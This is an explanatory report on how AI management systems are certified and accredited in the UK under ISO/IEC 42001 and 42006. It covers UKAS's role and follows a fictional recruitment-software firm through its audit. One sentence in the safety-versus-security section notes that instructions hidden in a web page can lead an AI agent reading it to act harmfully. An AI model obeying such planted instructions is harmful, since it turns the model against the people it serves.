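# Independent accreditation and audit of AI safety and security in the UK

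## Audit, certification and accreditation: who does what in the UK

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. A company can do this for its own systems, a customer can do it before buying, and an outside firm can do it for either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance goods or services. Only 84 were specialists, and 225 were AI developers. Some outside firms issue a certificate when they finish their work, and a national body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), can check whether a firm is fit to issue certificates.

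In the department's focus groups, people judging whether to trust a technology looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth, a certificate or a kitemark. A certificate's value depends on who issued it, what they examined and who checked the issuer, and the terms for these activities are easy to confuse.

### Who does the checking

The vocabulary is older than AI and grew out of the certification of manufactured goods. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out its current form. Conformity assessment is the general term for showing whether a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements.

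A first-party check is one that an organisation makes on itself or its own product, such as a developer testing its own model. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a hospital examining a supplier's diagnostic software before buying it. ISO also classes regulators as second parties when they act for consumers and the public. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result.

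An external auditor is not necessarily independent. If a company hires a consultant to run its internal audits and controls the work, ISO still counts them as first-party checks. The same would apply if an AI developer paid outside experts to attack its model and decided what they could try. The definition depends on control and interest, so a fee alone does not turn a third party into a first party, although it may well affect how the third party behaves.

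British policy documents apply this distinction more loosely. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives third-party providers two roles, verifying systems independently and supplying bespoke services to firms that lack the skills in-house. A provider doing bespoke work under its client's direction is making a first-party check in ISO's sense, even if it calls the work third-party.

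### Tests, inspections, audits and certificates

Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by following a procedure. The result can be a measurement without a pass or fail. In AI, a test of what a model or system does, or can do, under set conditions is usually called an evaluation. An inspector examines a thing and also decides whether it meets the requirements, using professional judgement where they are general.

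An audit is a systematic check of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a documented finding. The auditor needs the criteria before starting because they determine which evidence is relevant. Much AI evaluation differs from an audit because researchers test what a model can do without first defining what would count as failure.

An audit may lead to certification, which is a third party's written statement that an organisation, product, process or person meets a standard. ISO calls a company's equivalent statement about itself a declaration. Accreditation is a third party's formal confirmation that a certification body, laboratory or inspection body is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work. An AI company can therefore hold a certificate from an accredited body, but advertising its chatbot as "UKAS accredited" would confuse certification with accreditation.

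### A boiler and the person who fits it

A domestic gas boiler goes through most of these checks. The UK government sets out the rules for Great Britain in *Regulation 2016/426 and the Gas Appliances (Enforcement) and Miscellaneous Amendments Regulations 2018* (2025). The manufacturer must analyse the boiler's risks, design it to deal with them and draw up technical documentation. If the boiler is made in series, an independent body must also examine the design, and a further procedure covers production. If a UK body finds that the boiler does not meet an essential requirement, it must refuse the certificate and require the manufacturer to correct the fault. After getting the certificate, the manufacturer still signs its own declaration of conformity and remains responsible for the product.

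The Secretary of State approves the UK bodies that do this work. The UK government's *Guidelines on the appointment of UK conformity assessment bodies* recommend accreditation by UKAS, and an applicant who takes another route has to show that it is equivalent. One body that issues the certificates belongs to the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, whose group also sells certification.

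A boiler's certificate does not cover its installation, and bad fitting can make a sound boiler dangerous, so installers are checked separately. Gas engineers must demonstrate their competence before they can join the Gas Safe Register, and must renew that evidence every five years, according to the Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers' page *Assessment*. One route is a national certification scheme. Under Energy & Utility Skills' *Operational Requirements Document Edition 6* (2024), only a certification body with UKAS accreditation can issue the scheme's certificates. The register's inspectors also monitor gas work, as the Health and Safety Executive explains in *Gas Safe Register*.

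### From the standard to the accreditor

AI now has a similar chain of checks, though it covers the organisation rather than the product. It starts with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to control its AI risks.

Technical committees of ISO and the IEC write such standards, with national bodies such as BSI taking part. A published standard is good evidence of what its drafters agreed an organisation should do, but it is not evidence about any particular company. ISO does not certify anyone, so the term "ISO-certified" is slightly misleading shorthand. ISO also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

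A company then applies the standard to its own work. It can declare that it conforms without an independent check, but outsiders must then rely on the company's claim.

If customers want more than that, the company hires a certification body. Its auditors compare the management system with the requirements of the standard, and if they are satisfied, the body issues a certificate under its own name. ISO's *How to become a certification body* makes the issuing body responsible for the certificate. That body attests that the management system met the standard, within a stated scope, on the evidence its auditors gathered. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the standard. Under ISO's vocabulary standard, such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. It is also not a finding about any particular AI model, because a company can follow an orderly process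 for deciding which risks to accept and still accept one it should have rejected.

UKAS then assesses the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which added rules for AI in 2025. By accrediting the body, UKAS attests that the body is competent, impartial and consistent in that line of work. UKAS does not redo the body's audits, so accreditation makes the body's certificates more likely to be sound but does not guarantee each one.

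Accreditation also applies only within a defined scope, which can be narrow. Laboratories that test official food samples, for example, must be accredited by law. According to UKAS's consultation draft *Assessment and Accreditation of UK Official Food and Feed Laboratories* (2025), they may use only accredited methods on those samples, apart from certain exemptions. Unless UKAS has granted a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory validate new or modified methods itself, accreditation for one pesticide test does not cover another. By the same logic, a certification body's accreditation for quality management does not cover its audits of AI management.

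UKAS's counterparts abroad check its work through European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), an association of national accreditation bodies. According to UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network*, an EA team reviews its policies, procedures and services every four years and spends at least a week on site. UKAS (2025) reports that in the latest review, in November 2024, 11 experts from other accreditation bodies compared its work with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and noted a few minor areas for improvement. UKAS kept its place in EA's mutual recognition agreement, under which the other signatories treat UKAS-accredited certificates as technically equivalent to their own.

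That result is weak evidence about AI in particular. The review came more than a year before BMTA's *AI*, a trade association's news page, reported in January 2026 that UKAS had granted BSI the world's first accreditation for certifying AI. The next full review is due in November 2028. There is also no higher authority above the peer evaluators, who come from bodies that undergo the same kind of review.

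Each body in this chain vouches for the one below it, and only the certification body's auditors routinely examine the company. All the attestations can be correct even if no outsider has tested the company's AI system.

### UKAS's legal position

The government set up UKAS in 1995 by merging several public and private bodies. Its present authority comes from regulation 3 of *The Accreditation Regulations 2009*, which appoints it as the national accreditation body. The appointment gives effect to Regulation 765/2008, a European law that the UK kept, with amendments, for Great Britain after leaving the EU. The EU version still applies in Northern Ireland. Both versions require the government to appoint a single not-for-profit accreditation body.

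UKAS is a company limited by guarantee, not a government department, and gets most of its income from fees charged to the bodies it accredits. The 2009 regulations cap those fees at its costs plus a fair and reasonable amount towards its other spending. A body that UKAS turns down can appeal to UKAS and then ask for a panel of three people who are not UKAS staff. The panel can only make a recommendation, and UKAS's chief executive makes the final decision.

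The Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) sets out the working relationship between ministers and UKAS. It is not legally binding, and either side can end it on 12 months' notice. Under it, ministers set annual priorities for UKAS and recognise only UKAS's accreditation of UK bodies, in both voluntary and compulsory fields. An appendix lists the kinds of accreditation UKAS may offer. The list already included accreditation of bodies that certify management systems, so UKAS could take on AI management systems without new legislation.

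UKAS has a monopoly on accreditation but not on certification. Where the law does not require accreditation, a firm with no link to UKAS may audit a company and sell it a certificate. The Department for Business and Trade's guidance *Accreditation*, last updated in March 2026, acknowledges that the trend towards unaccredited certification worries established certification bodies. A firm that falsely suggests it holds accreditation under Regulation 765/2008 may be committing an offence under the rules on misleading marketing. A firm also needs the Secretary of State's approval to use "accredited" in its name.

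ISO tells buyers that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certification body without it may still be reputable. However, nobody with public authority has checked whether an unaccredited body is reputable. Buyers can check whether a certificate is accredited using CertCheck, UKAS's public search service, or CertSearch, an international database that ISO points to.

### Safety, security and the four things an auditor can examine

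Safety measures protect people from harmful or unreliable behaviour by an AI system, while security measures protect the system from theft, tampering and attack. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose without any attacker being involved, that is a safety failure. Stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is a security breach even if the chatbot still answers patients correctly. One kind of failure can lead to the other. For example, someone who hides instructions in a web page may get an AI agent that reads the page to do something harmful. But assessing safety and assessing security require different evidence and skills, and a specialist in access controls may not know how to judge medical advice.

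An auditor can examine four things. One is the organisation, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines through its management system. Another is the security of the AI system, meaning who can reach the model and its data and how well the defences work. For both, much of the evidence is in documents, records, interviews and technical controls.

A third object of audit is the system's behaviour, which an auditor assesses by running the system or at least studying its outputs. BSI sells a service that assesses algorithms, models and datasets to verify that an AI system performs as intended. How much an auditor can check depends on access, which in the government's roadmap ranges from relevant documents alone to the full inner workings of the system. Test methods are also less settled than they are for a product such as a boiler, because technical standards for AI are, in the government's assessment,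 still developing. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national institute for the science of measurement, is working on repeatable and comparable ways to test AI at a new Centre for AI Measurement. It holds a four-year contract for the centre worth £10.5 million before VAT, listed on Find a Tender as *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026).

The fourth object is the developer as a whole. It matters most for the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, where a reviewer may want to consider management, security, test results and release decisions together. The government tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The newer name can be confusing because the roadmap describes the institute's concern as security risks posed by advanced AI, and many of these are dangers a model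 creates for other people, separate from the risk that someone will steal the model.

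## How an AI management system is audited against ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how an organisation controls its AI, including who makes decisions and what they must check and record before deciding. In this section's example, Pennine Shortlist Ltd, a fictional Leeds company with 60 staff, sells Pennine Rank, software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for an employer. A hospital trust that buys the software has asked whether Pennine holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

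### What the standard requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. According to the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023), CEN, a European standards organisation, approved the same text as a European standard in March 2026, and its rules gave national members, including the UK's, until September to adopt it.

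A company first sets out in writing what its management system will cover. It has a lot of freedom in this. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from an industry group called AIQI Consortium, confirms that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. Pennine includes Pennine Rank and leaves out a second product, still on trial, that scores video interviews. Pennine also has to work out its role. It develops and supplies the software, employers are its customers, and the applicants are what the standard calls AI subjects.

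Top management must then adopt an AI policy, provide the resources to carry it out, and give someone the authority to keep the management system in line with the standard and report on its performance. An auditor will expect to meet the directors, because a compliance manager cannot show the directors' commitment for them.

The AI risk assessment comes next. The company sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then judges how likely each risk is and what the consequences would be for the company, for individuals and for society. Someone who repeats the assessment should get comparable results. The standard does not set an acceptable error rate or an acceptable gap between groups, so Pennine must choose its own. It compares applicants over 50 with younger applicants who have similar qualifications. Pennine will release a version only if the share of older applicants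 who reach the top fifth of a ranking is at least 90% of the share of younger applicants who do. Designated managers must approve any remaining risk.

A separate AI system impact assessment covers how the system affects people. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and its results feed into the risk assessment. Under the standard's guidance, companies should consider effects on people's life opportunities, which clearly covers job applicants. Sajewski (2024), in *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?*, a guide from the certification body Schellman, identifies this assessment as going beyond other familiar ISO standards.

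In its assessment, Pennine finds that an employer could misuse the product by rejecting everyone below a cut-off without reading their applications, so Pennine's contracts forbid automatic rejection. Pennine also requires staff to repeat the assessment before any significant change to the product.

The company then chooses controls, which are measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them in nine areas.

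| Area | Controls | Evidence an auditor might ask Pennine for |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | The policy, its approval and the date of its last review |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Job responsibilities and a log of concerns raised by staff |
| Resources | 5 | An inventory of data, tools, computers and skills, including a language model bought from a supplier |
| Impact assessment | 4 | The assessment for Pennine Rank, including effects on disabled applicants |
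| System life cycle | 9 | Design documents, test results, release approvals and event logs |
| Data | 5 | The source and quality checks for past hiring records used in training |
| Information for others | 4 | Instructions for employers, complaints from applicants and an incident plan |
| Use of AI | 3 | Rules on permitted uses and checks that staff follow them |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Contracts that divide responsibility between Pennine, its supplier and employers |

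A company does not have to use every control and can design its own, but it must compare its choices with Annex A and produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. An employer that only buys ranking software could justify leaving out most of the controls on designing a model, but Pennine could not because it builds one. Another annex gives detailed advice on carrying out the controls, which a company may depart from without explaining why in the statement.

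The company must also run internal audits, using auditors who can be objective. Sajewski notes that the auditors can be qualified outsiders or staff who do not run the management system. Top management must review the results. When someone finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, the company must correct it and deal with the consequences. It must also find the cause, look for the same fault elsewhere and check that its remedy worked.

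### Application and audit time

Pennine now applies to a certification body and describes its proposed scope, sites, staff and AI systems. The certification body uses this information to choose auditors who understand both the technology and the recruitment business, and to decide how long the audit should take.

Some companies pay for a preliminary visit before the certification audit. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), allows this visit only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready. The certification body may not recommend specific solutions, carry out the client's internal audits under another name, or use the visit to justify a shorter certification audit.

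The line can be hard to draw in practice. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Pre-Certification Assessment* describes an informal service that highlights gaps and weaknesses and offers guidance before the formal audit. Under the rule, an assessor could tell Pennine that it has no procedure for supplier changes, but not which procedure to adopt.

The certification body must also ask in advance whether Pennine intends to withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need it, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access. Pennine does not want copies of real applications to leave its premises, so it agrees to let the auditors view them, with the names removed, on a company computer.

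ISO/IEC 42006 has an annex on audit time and another with worked examples. According to the audit firm Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, audit time depends on headcount, the organisation's complexity and its role in relation to AI. This is usual for management systems. The IAF (2015), an international association of accreditation bodies, tells certification bodies to start with the number of personnel, including temporary and part-time staff, and then consider other factors.

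The relevant headcount includes only staff whose role affects the AI management system, even indirectly, and Sensiba recommends going through job descriptions to find them. At Pennine that gives 38 of the 60 staff, including developers, testers, customer support and the directors who approve releases. The certification body then adjusts the starting figure. Pennine's single office would tend to shorten the audit, while developing its own model would tend to lengthen it. The maturity of the management system and the company's experience with other standards also matter, as the AIQI Consortium points out. A low count would save Pennine money by shortening the audit, but the auditors would have less time to look at records.

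### Stage 1: the documents

The initial audit has two stages. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a guide for clients of a UK certification body, describes the first as a document review and planning visit that usually lasts two days. The auditors check whether the required documents exist and are in use, because otherwise a second visit would have little point. They review the scope, the policy, the statement of applicability, the risk treatment plans and the records of internal audits and management reviews.

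Much of this involves comparing one document with another. Pennine's risk assessment lists the risk that its supplier might change the language model without notice, and its statement of applicability includes the control on suppliers. But Pennine has no procedure for detecting such a change or testing its effects. The auditor reports the gap, and Pennine has to deal with it before stage 2. LRQA also has someone independent review the stage 1 work before it confirms the second visit.

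### Stage 2: interviews and samples

At stage 2 the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. LRQA expects the company to have completed at least one internal audit and one management review covering the scope by then. Its auditors visit the relevant departments with guides, meet senior management and discuss their findings with staff each day.

Pennine has released 12 versions of its software in the past year. The auditor chooses four of them herself, including the largest change and an emergency fix, and asks for their files. For each version, she checks where any new training data came from, whether the test results met Pennine's 90% criterion, who approved the release and what monitoring showed afterwards. She also asks a developer what happens when a version fails a test and compares the answer with the written procedure.

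The auditor then works in the other direction, picking a complaint from a 58-year-old applicant and following it through the support log to the investigation and any change to the software. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system responsible.

As well as reading documents, the auditor tests controls. LRQA's audit includes functional tests of a sample of them. At Pennine, the auditor might ask an engineer to try to publish an unapproved version on a test server and watch whether the release software blocks it. Feeding the ranking model her own set of applications to see whom it favours would be an evaluation of the system, which is a separate job from the audit.

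If an auditor selects four of 12 files at random and one of the 12 is defective, she has a one-in-three chance of selecting it. If three are defective, her chance of selecting at least one rises to about 75%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting recurring problems than single lapses. LRQA warns its clients that a lack of findings in an area does not mean the area has no problems.

### One minor fault and one major one

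LRQA grades nonconformities as minor or major. A minor one is a weakness that needs attention but has not significantly affected what the management system can do. A major one can be the absence of a whole element of the system, a failure to carry one out, or any situation that raises significant doubt about whether the company can meet its own policy, its legal obligations or the standard.

The file on Pennine's emergency fix has no release approval. It contains test results that meet the criterion, but the product director was on holiday and nobody had authority to sign in her place. The other three files are complete. The auditor records a minor nonconformity. Pennine appoints a deputy and checks the eight files outside the sample for the same fault. A minor nonconformity need not prevent certification, but LRQA requires the company to set out its corrective action before certification,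 and an auditor follows it up at the next visit.

The largest change came in March, when Pennine added a button that lets an employer reject the bottom half of a ranking at once. This removed the main safeguard in its impact assessment. Pennine's own rule required a new assessment before the release, but nobody carried one out. The auditor finds no assessment for the year's two other significant changes either, so she records a major nonconformity because the company is not following its rule.

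She has not shown that the button harmed anyone, and she does not need to. But grading involves judgement, and if Pennine had assessed the other two changes properly, another auditor might reasonably have treated the March omission as minor.

LRQA will not recommend approval while a major nonconformity is open, so it delays the certificate and returns for a follow-up audit. Pennine withdraws the button and finds the cause, which is that product managers could schedule a release without telling the person responsible for assessments. It changes the release software to block significant changes until that person approves them. It then carries out the missing assessments and decides not to bring the button back. At the follow-up visit, the auditor checks a recent release to see whether the new approval step works.

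### The decision and the certificate

The lead auditor can only recommend certification. At LRQA, the recommendation depends on an independent technical review by the company's office. *ISO 42001*, a guide from another certification body, TÜV NORD, also describes an independent certification decision after the audits. The purpose is to have someone who did not spend days working with the client judge the case. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the people who review audit reports to have much the same technical knowledge as the auditors, so that they can question the findings as well as check the paperwork.

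The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it. It must also make clear that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Pennine's might read:

> Pennine Shortlist Ltd, Leeds. Artificial intelligence management system for the design, development, testing, supply and support of Pennine Rank, software that ranks job applicants for employers. Statement of applicability version 3, 12 June 2026. This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

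The scope excludes the interview-scoring product and the hospital trust's own use of the rankings. Pennine can advertise its certified management system, but it cannot put a "certified" badge on Pennine Rank. To find out which controls Pennine adopted, the trust would need to see version 3 of the statement. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so the trust may have to make access to the statement a condition of the contract.

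### Surveillance, suspension and renewal

A certificate normally runs for three years, with shorter surveillance visits during that time. LRQA usually makes them every six months and TÜV NORD every year. Auditors look at complaints, incidents, internal audits, progress on earlier findings and changes to the management system. At its current pace, Pennine would release six versions between LRQA's visits and 12 between TÜV NORD's, so most of the time its staff have to apply the controls correctly without an auditor checking.

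If LRQA finds at the first surveillance visit that Pennine has again skipped an impact assessment, despite the new step in its release software, that could well be another major nonconformity. LRQA would then arrange a special visit, normally within three months, which it treats as the first phase of suspending and withdrawing approval. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires a certification body to suspend a client's certificate if the client refuses to allow surveillance or recertification audits when they are due. The certificate is invalid during a suspension. If the client does not resolve the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

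Pennine must make a formal request to LRQA before it can add the interview-scoring product to the certificate, and the auditors may repeat the document review. The amended certificate keeps its old expiry date. At the end of the three years, LRQA carries out a renewal audit much like stage 2, but first reviews trends in complaints and findings to identify areas that need closer attention.

A company can also change certification bodies partway through. In *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, ERM CVS offers transfers to companies that already hold an accredited certificate, after a review of the certificate's status and scope and the company's audit history. Pennine could not avoid its major nonconformity by transferring if the new body read the old reports carefully.

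### Who holds certificates

In January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had gained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and described itself as one of the first frontier AI developers to do so (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman issued the certificate under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body. Anthropic's help pages list the certificate for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface that other firms use to build on its models, and direct users of its consumer plans to a different page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records the certification, with a date of October 2025.

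Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor checks that the company has set criteria for testing whether its AI systems behave as intended, and that it carries out those tests. Anthropic's announcement lists rigorous testing of this kind among the key elements of its framework, which a reader could easily misread as saying that Schellman had tested Claude.

British certification bodies began working with the standard soon after its publication. LRQA certified Emirates Health Services, a public health provider in the United Arab Emirates, in April 2024, according to FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification training* (2025). That certificate could not have carried UKAS accreditation at first, because no body held that accreditation for this standard until BSI gained it in November 2025 (BSI, 2025).

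Dynascale, a smaller technology group on the Isle of Man, which is not part of the UK, resembles Pennine. It sells AI and workforce management software. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported that the British Assessment Bureau had certified the group. The auditors found no nonconformities, but it is hard to tell from outside whether that reflects a well-run company or a lucky sample. Dynascale had also extended its "certified practices" to newer products, including a compliance platform and a marketing app. Those products are not necessarily within the certificate's scope, and a customer would have to read the scope statement to find out.

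### Can a certified company sell an unsafe system?

Pennine could pass every stage of this audit and still sell software that treats older applicants badly, because ISO/IEC 42001 gives the auditor no threshold of its own to apply. Suppose Pennine had set its criterion at 60% instead of 90%, and its tests showed that older applicants reach the top fifth at 65% of the rate of equally qualified younger ones. The software would meet the criterion, and Pennine could pass if a manager accepted the remaining risk and staff filed the right records.

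She can still object on some grounds. LRQA's auditors require a client to show that its assessment of AI risks is relevant and appropriate, and the client's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. If Pennine's policy also promised equal treatment, a 60% criterion would be difficult to defend. But this argument depends on the company's practice conflicting with its own commitments, so a company that promised less would be harder to fault.

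There may be even less evidence to audit at a young company. The AIQI Consortium notes that a new organisation may be able to gain a certificate before it is fully operational, in which case there would be little or no record of how its product affects people.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) provides some evidence of what a review of documents can miss. The researchers took a facial emotion recognition system through a full cycle of self-certification, using a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Their first assessment found that the training and test data contained too little demographic information to judge fairness, a gap that a good process audit might also have caught. Technical testing, as they improved the system, then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance, which came to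 light only when they ran the system. The evidence is limited because this was not an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and the researchers were assessing a system they had rebuilt themselves, on only two of the questionnaire's six dimensions.

A good reply to the objection is that an outsider can check repeatedly for faults in a process. If an impact assessment is missing, any auditor who asks for it will find that out, and a different auditor can ask again the next year. Pennine replaces its software every month, and its release procedure applies to every version, while a test result applies to only one version and one set of test applications. The March fault also shows how a process audit can expose a danger early, since the auditor did not have to wait for rejected applicants to prove that the button had harmed them.

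This reply works well for a skipped step, but it is much less convincing for a harm that nobody at Pennine thought of, because no record would be missing. Auditors will also agree more readily on whether an assessment exists than on whether it was good, so the checks that are easiest to repeat may be the least thorough.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a scheme that certifies AI products can use a management-system certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid duplicating tests, but the product still needs its own assessment. The hospital trust could take a similar approach without a formal scheme. It could accept the certificate as evidence that Pennine has a working routine for fairness tests, then ask for the results for the version it is about to buy.

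## How the auditors themselves are checked

The hospital trust that wants to buy Pennine Rank will probably never meet the auditor who examined Pennine, so it needs some reason to think that she was competent and had no stake in the result. UKAS can provide one by checking certification bodies. It reads their procedures, visits their offices and sits in on their audits. It judges the bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, for AI, ISO/IEC 42006 as well.

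### Application and head-office assessment

To apply to UKAS for accreditation, a certification body submits a signed agreement, proof of its legal status, a description of its management system and supporting technical documents. According to UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021), UKAS takes the application no further until the applicant has paid the fee. An application in a field new to UKAS, as AI was, may also need a development project, which is likely to cost more and take longer.

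UKAS then works out which assessors it needs and for how many days. The lead assessor is normally a permanent UKAS employee, and outside specialists can join the team for their technical knowledge. UKAS names the team in advance so that the applicant can object to anyone with a conflict of interest.

UKAS strongly recommends a pre-assessment for bodies that are new to accreditation. Assessors can point out gaps at that stage but may not advise on how to fill them, because UKAS must not act as a consultant to a body it will later assess. A certification body follows much the same rule when it visits a client before an audit.

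At the head office, the assessors examine how the body runs its whole operation. For example, they could check Pennine's file to see how the body worked out the length of the audit, why it thought this auditor could judge recruitment software, and who decided to certify. They also assess any other fixed office where the body does key work.

### Watching an audit

UKAS also watches audits, because it cannot judge from a file how well an auditor questions an engineer. A new applicant that wants to certify management systems must let UKAS watch at least one stage 1 audit and one stage 2 audit. UKAS expects these visits to cover at least a quarter of the fields in the application, and more if the fields are high-risk. The applicant sends a list of its upcoming audits, with the auditors and clients, and UKAS chooses which ones to watch.

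Suppose UKAS had chosen Pennine's stage 2 audit, and the auditor had accepted the March release without asking for an impact assessment. The UKAS assessor has access to the same documents as she does, so he might notice the omission. Unless it posed an immediate risk to health and safety, he would say nothing in front of Pennine and raise it with her team afterwards, because he is there to find out what she does without help.

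Auditors know when UKAS is watching, so they probably prepare more carefully for those audits. UKAS reduces this problem by choosing which audit to watch and by checking records of audits it did not attend. It can also assess a body without notice, although that would be awkward to arrange for an audit on a client's premises. In exceptional cases, it interviews an audit team in depth about a finished audit instead of watching one.

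When a certification body that is already accredited for one management-system standard applies for another, UKAS treats this as an extension of scope and normally requires at least one witnessed audit instead of two. Several of the certifiers that applied for AI accreditation were in this position. UKAS may well have witnessed more than the minimum in such a new field, since it reported in September 2025 that it was witnessing AI audits in the UK, the US, China and India.

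### The decision and the published scope

The assessors only recommend a decision, and someone at UKAS who was not on the assessment team makes it. According to UKAS's *The Accreditation Decision-Making Process*, this person checks whether the team examined enough of the proposed scope, whether the nonconformities are appropriate and whether the findings support the recommendation. UKAS makes about 2,000 decisions a year. Decision-makers query about 15% of them with the assessors, and less than 1% need further work involving the customer. The low figure could mean that the assessments are thorough or that the decision-makers are lenient.

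The provisional decision usually takes one or two months. A new applicant has up to three months to correct its nonconformities and must show UKAS the cause and extent of each one. The final decision generally comes two to four weeks after UKAS closes the last one.

UKAS then publishes a schedule that defines what the accreditation covers. Its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI, dated 17 April, runs to 34 pages. For quality management, it lists the industries in which BSI may certify organisations, which include electricity supply but not nuclear generation.

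The AI entry is much shorter. It lists four client roles (developer, provider, user and producer) and two of BSI's internal procedures. It does not mention any industry or type of AI, so the hospital trust could not tell from it whether UKAS had looked at BSI's ability to audit recruitment software. Only one of BSI's 15 listed offices, Milton Keynes, has a tick for AI, but the schedule allows BSI to issue AI certificates in other countries too.

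### Surveillance and sanctions

Accreditation runs in four-year cycles. UKAS typically returns six months after first granting accreditation and then every year, with a full reassessment in the fourth year. Each year it visits the certification body's head office and watches some of its audits, and over the four years it must cover the whole scope of the accreditation. If the body has a committee to protect its impartiality, UKAS sits in on at least one meeting per cycle. After a surveillance visit, UKAS's lead assessor can normally confirm the accreditation without an independent decision-maker.

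UKAS can suspend or withdraw a body's accreditation, and a body risks a sanction if it fails to get UKAS assessors into a client's audit. UKAS updates its public list, *Organisations under sanction* (2026), every week. On 26 October it listed 19 accreditations withdrawn in the previous 12 months and 25 under imposed suspension. Most belonged to laboratories and inspection bodies, and only two were for certifying management systems. UKAS withdrew the accreditation of ABAC Center of Excellence in November 2025 and suspended that of the British Board of Agrément, a construction certifier, in February 2026.

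### What ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces the requirements of both standards clause by clause. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body must look for anything that could bias its judgement, including its ownership, its finances and any commission it pays for new clients. It must record what it has done about each threat and consult a balanced group of interested parties. If a threat is unacceptable, for example when a subsidiary asks its parent company for a certificate, the body must refuse to certify.

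Neither the body nor any company it controls may sell advice on management systems. Someone who has advised a client should normally take no part in that client's certification for at least two years afterwards. The body must also stay separate from independent consultants. If Pennine's consultant had promised a quicker certificate from a particular body, that body would have had to correct the claim.

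These rules separate auditing from advice, but the client still chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor has to show that commercial pressure does not compromise its decisions, which is much harder to check than whether it sells consultancy.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body defines the knowledge and skills that each job requires, tests people before they start and periodically observes each auditor at work. UKAS therefore has to judge whether the body's criteria are demanding enough as well as whether the auditors meet them.

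The standard also restricts what outsiders can find out. Anyone can normally ask a certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. Almost everything else about the client is confidential unless the client agrees to release it, so the hospital trust could not get Pennine's list of nonconformities from the certification body. UKAS can see the underlying records and may be the only outsider that does.

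### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42006 came out on 7 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). It extends the ban on consultancy to information security, data protection and risk management, so a certification body could not act as Pennine's outside data protection officer and also certify its AI management. It also forbids certification bodies to outsource AI certification work to other organisations, although they can still contract individual auditors.

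It also sets minimum qualifications, which NABCB lists in detail. An AI auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- a minimum of four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of experience that relates to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits
- at least ten audit days, or three full management system audits, in the past five years.

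The leader of an audit team needs more experience, including three audits supervised by someone who has already done three against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could have met that requirement when the standard was new. For up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can replace the AI ones. A team leader in 2026 may therefore have taken part in many security audits but very few AI audits.

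One year of work related to AI is not much. A data protection specialist who spent a year reviewing AI purchases could plausibly qualify without having built or tested a model. The standard partly addresses this by requiring every team member to understand basic AI concepts and the life cycle of an AI system, and the team as a whole to know about algorithms, machine learning, data quality and bias. Sharing knowledge this way is sensible for a large audit, but at a company of Pennine's size the team may be one or two people, so each has to know a lot more.

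The certification body decides which technical areas it covers, such as image recognition or fraud detection, and what its auditors must know about each. This is partly why BSI's public schedule is so short. The details are in BSI's own documents, which UKAS can read but buyers normally cannot.

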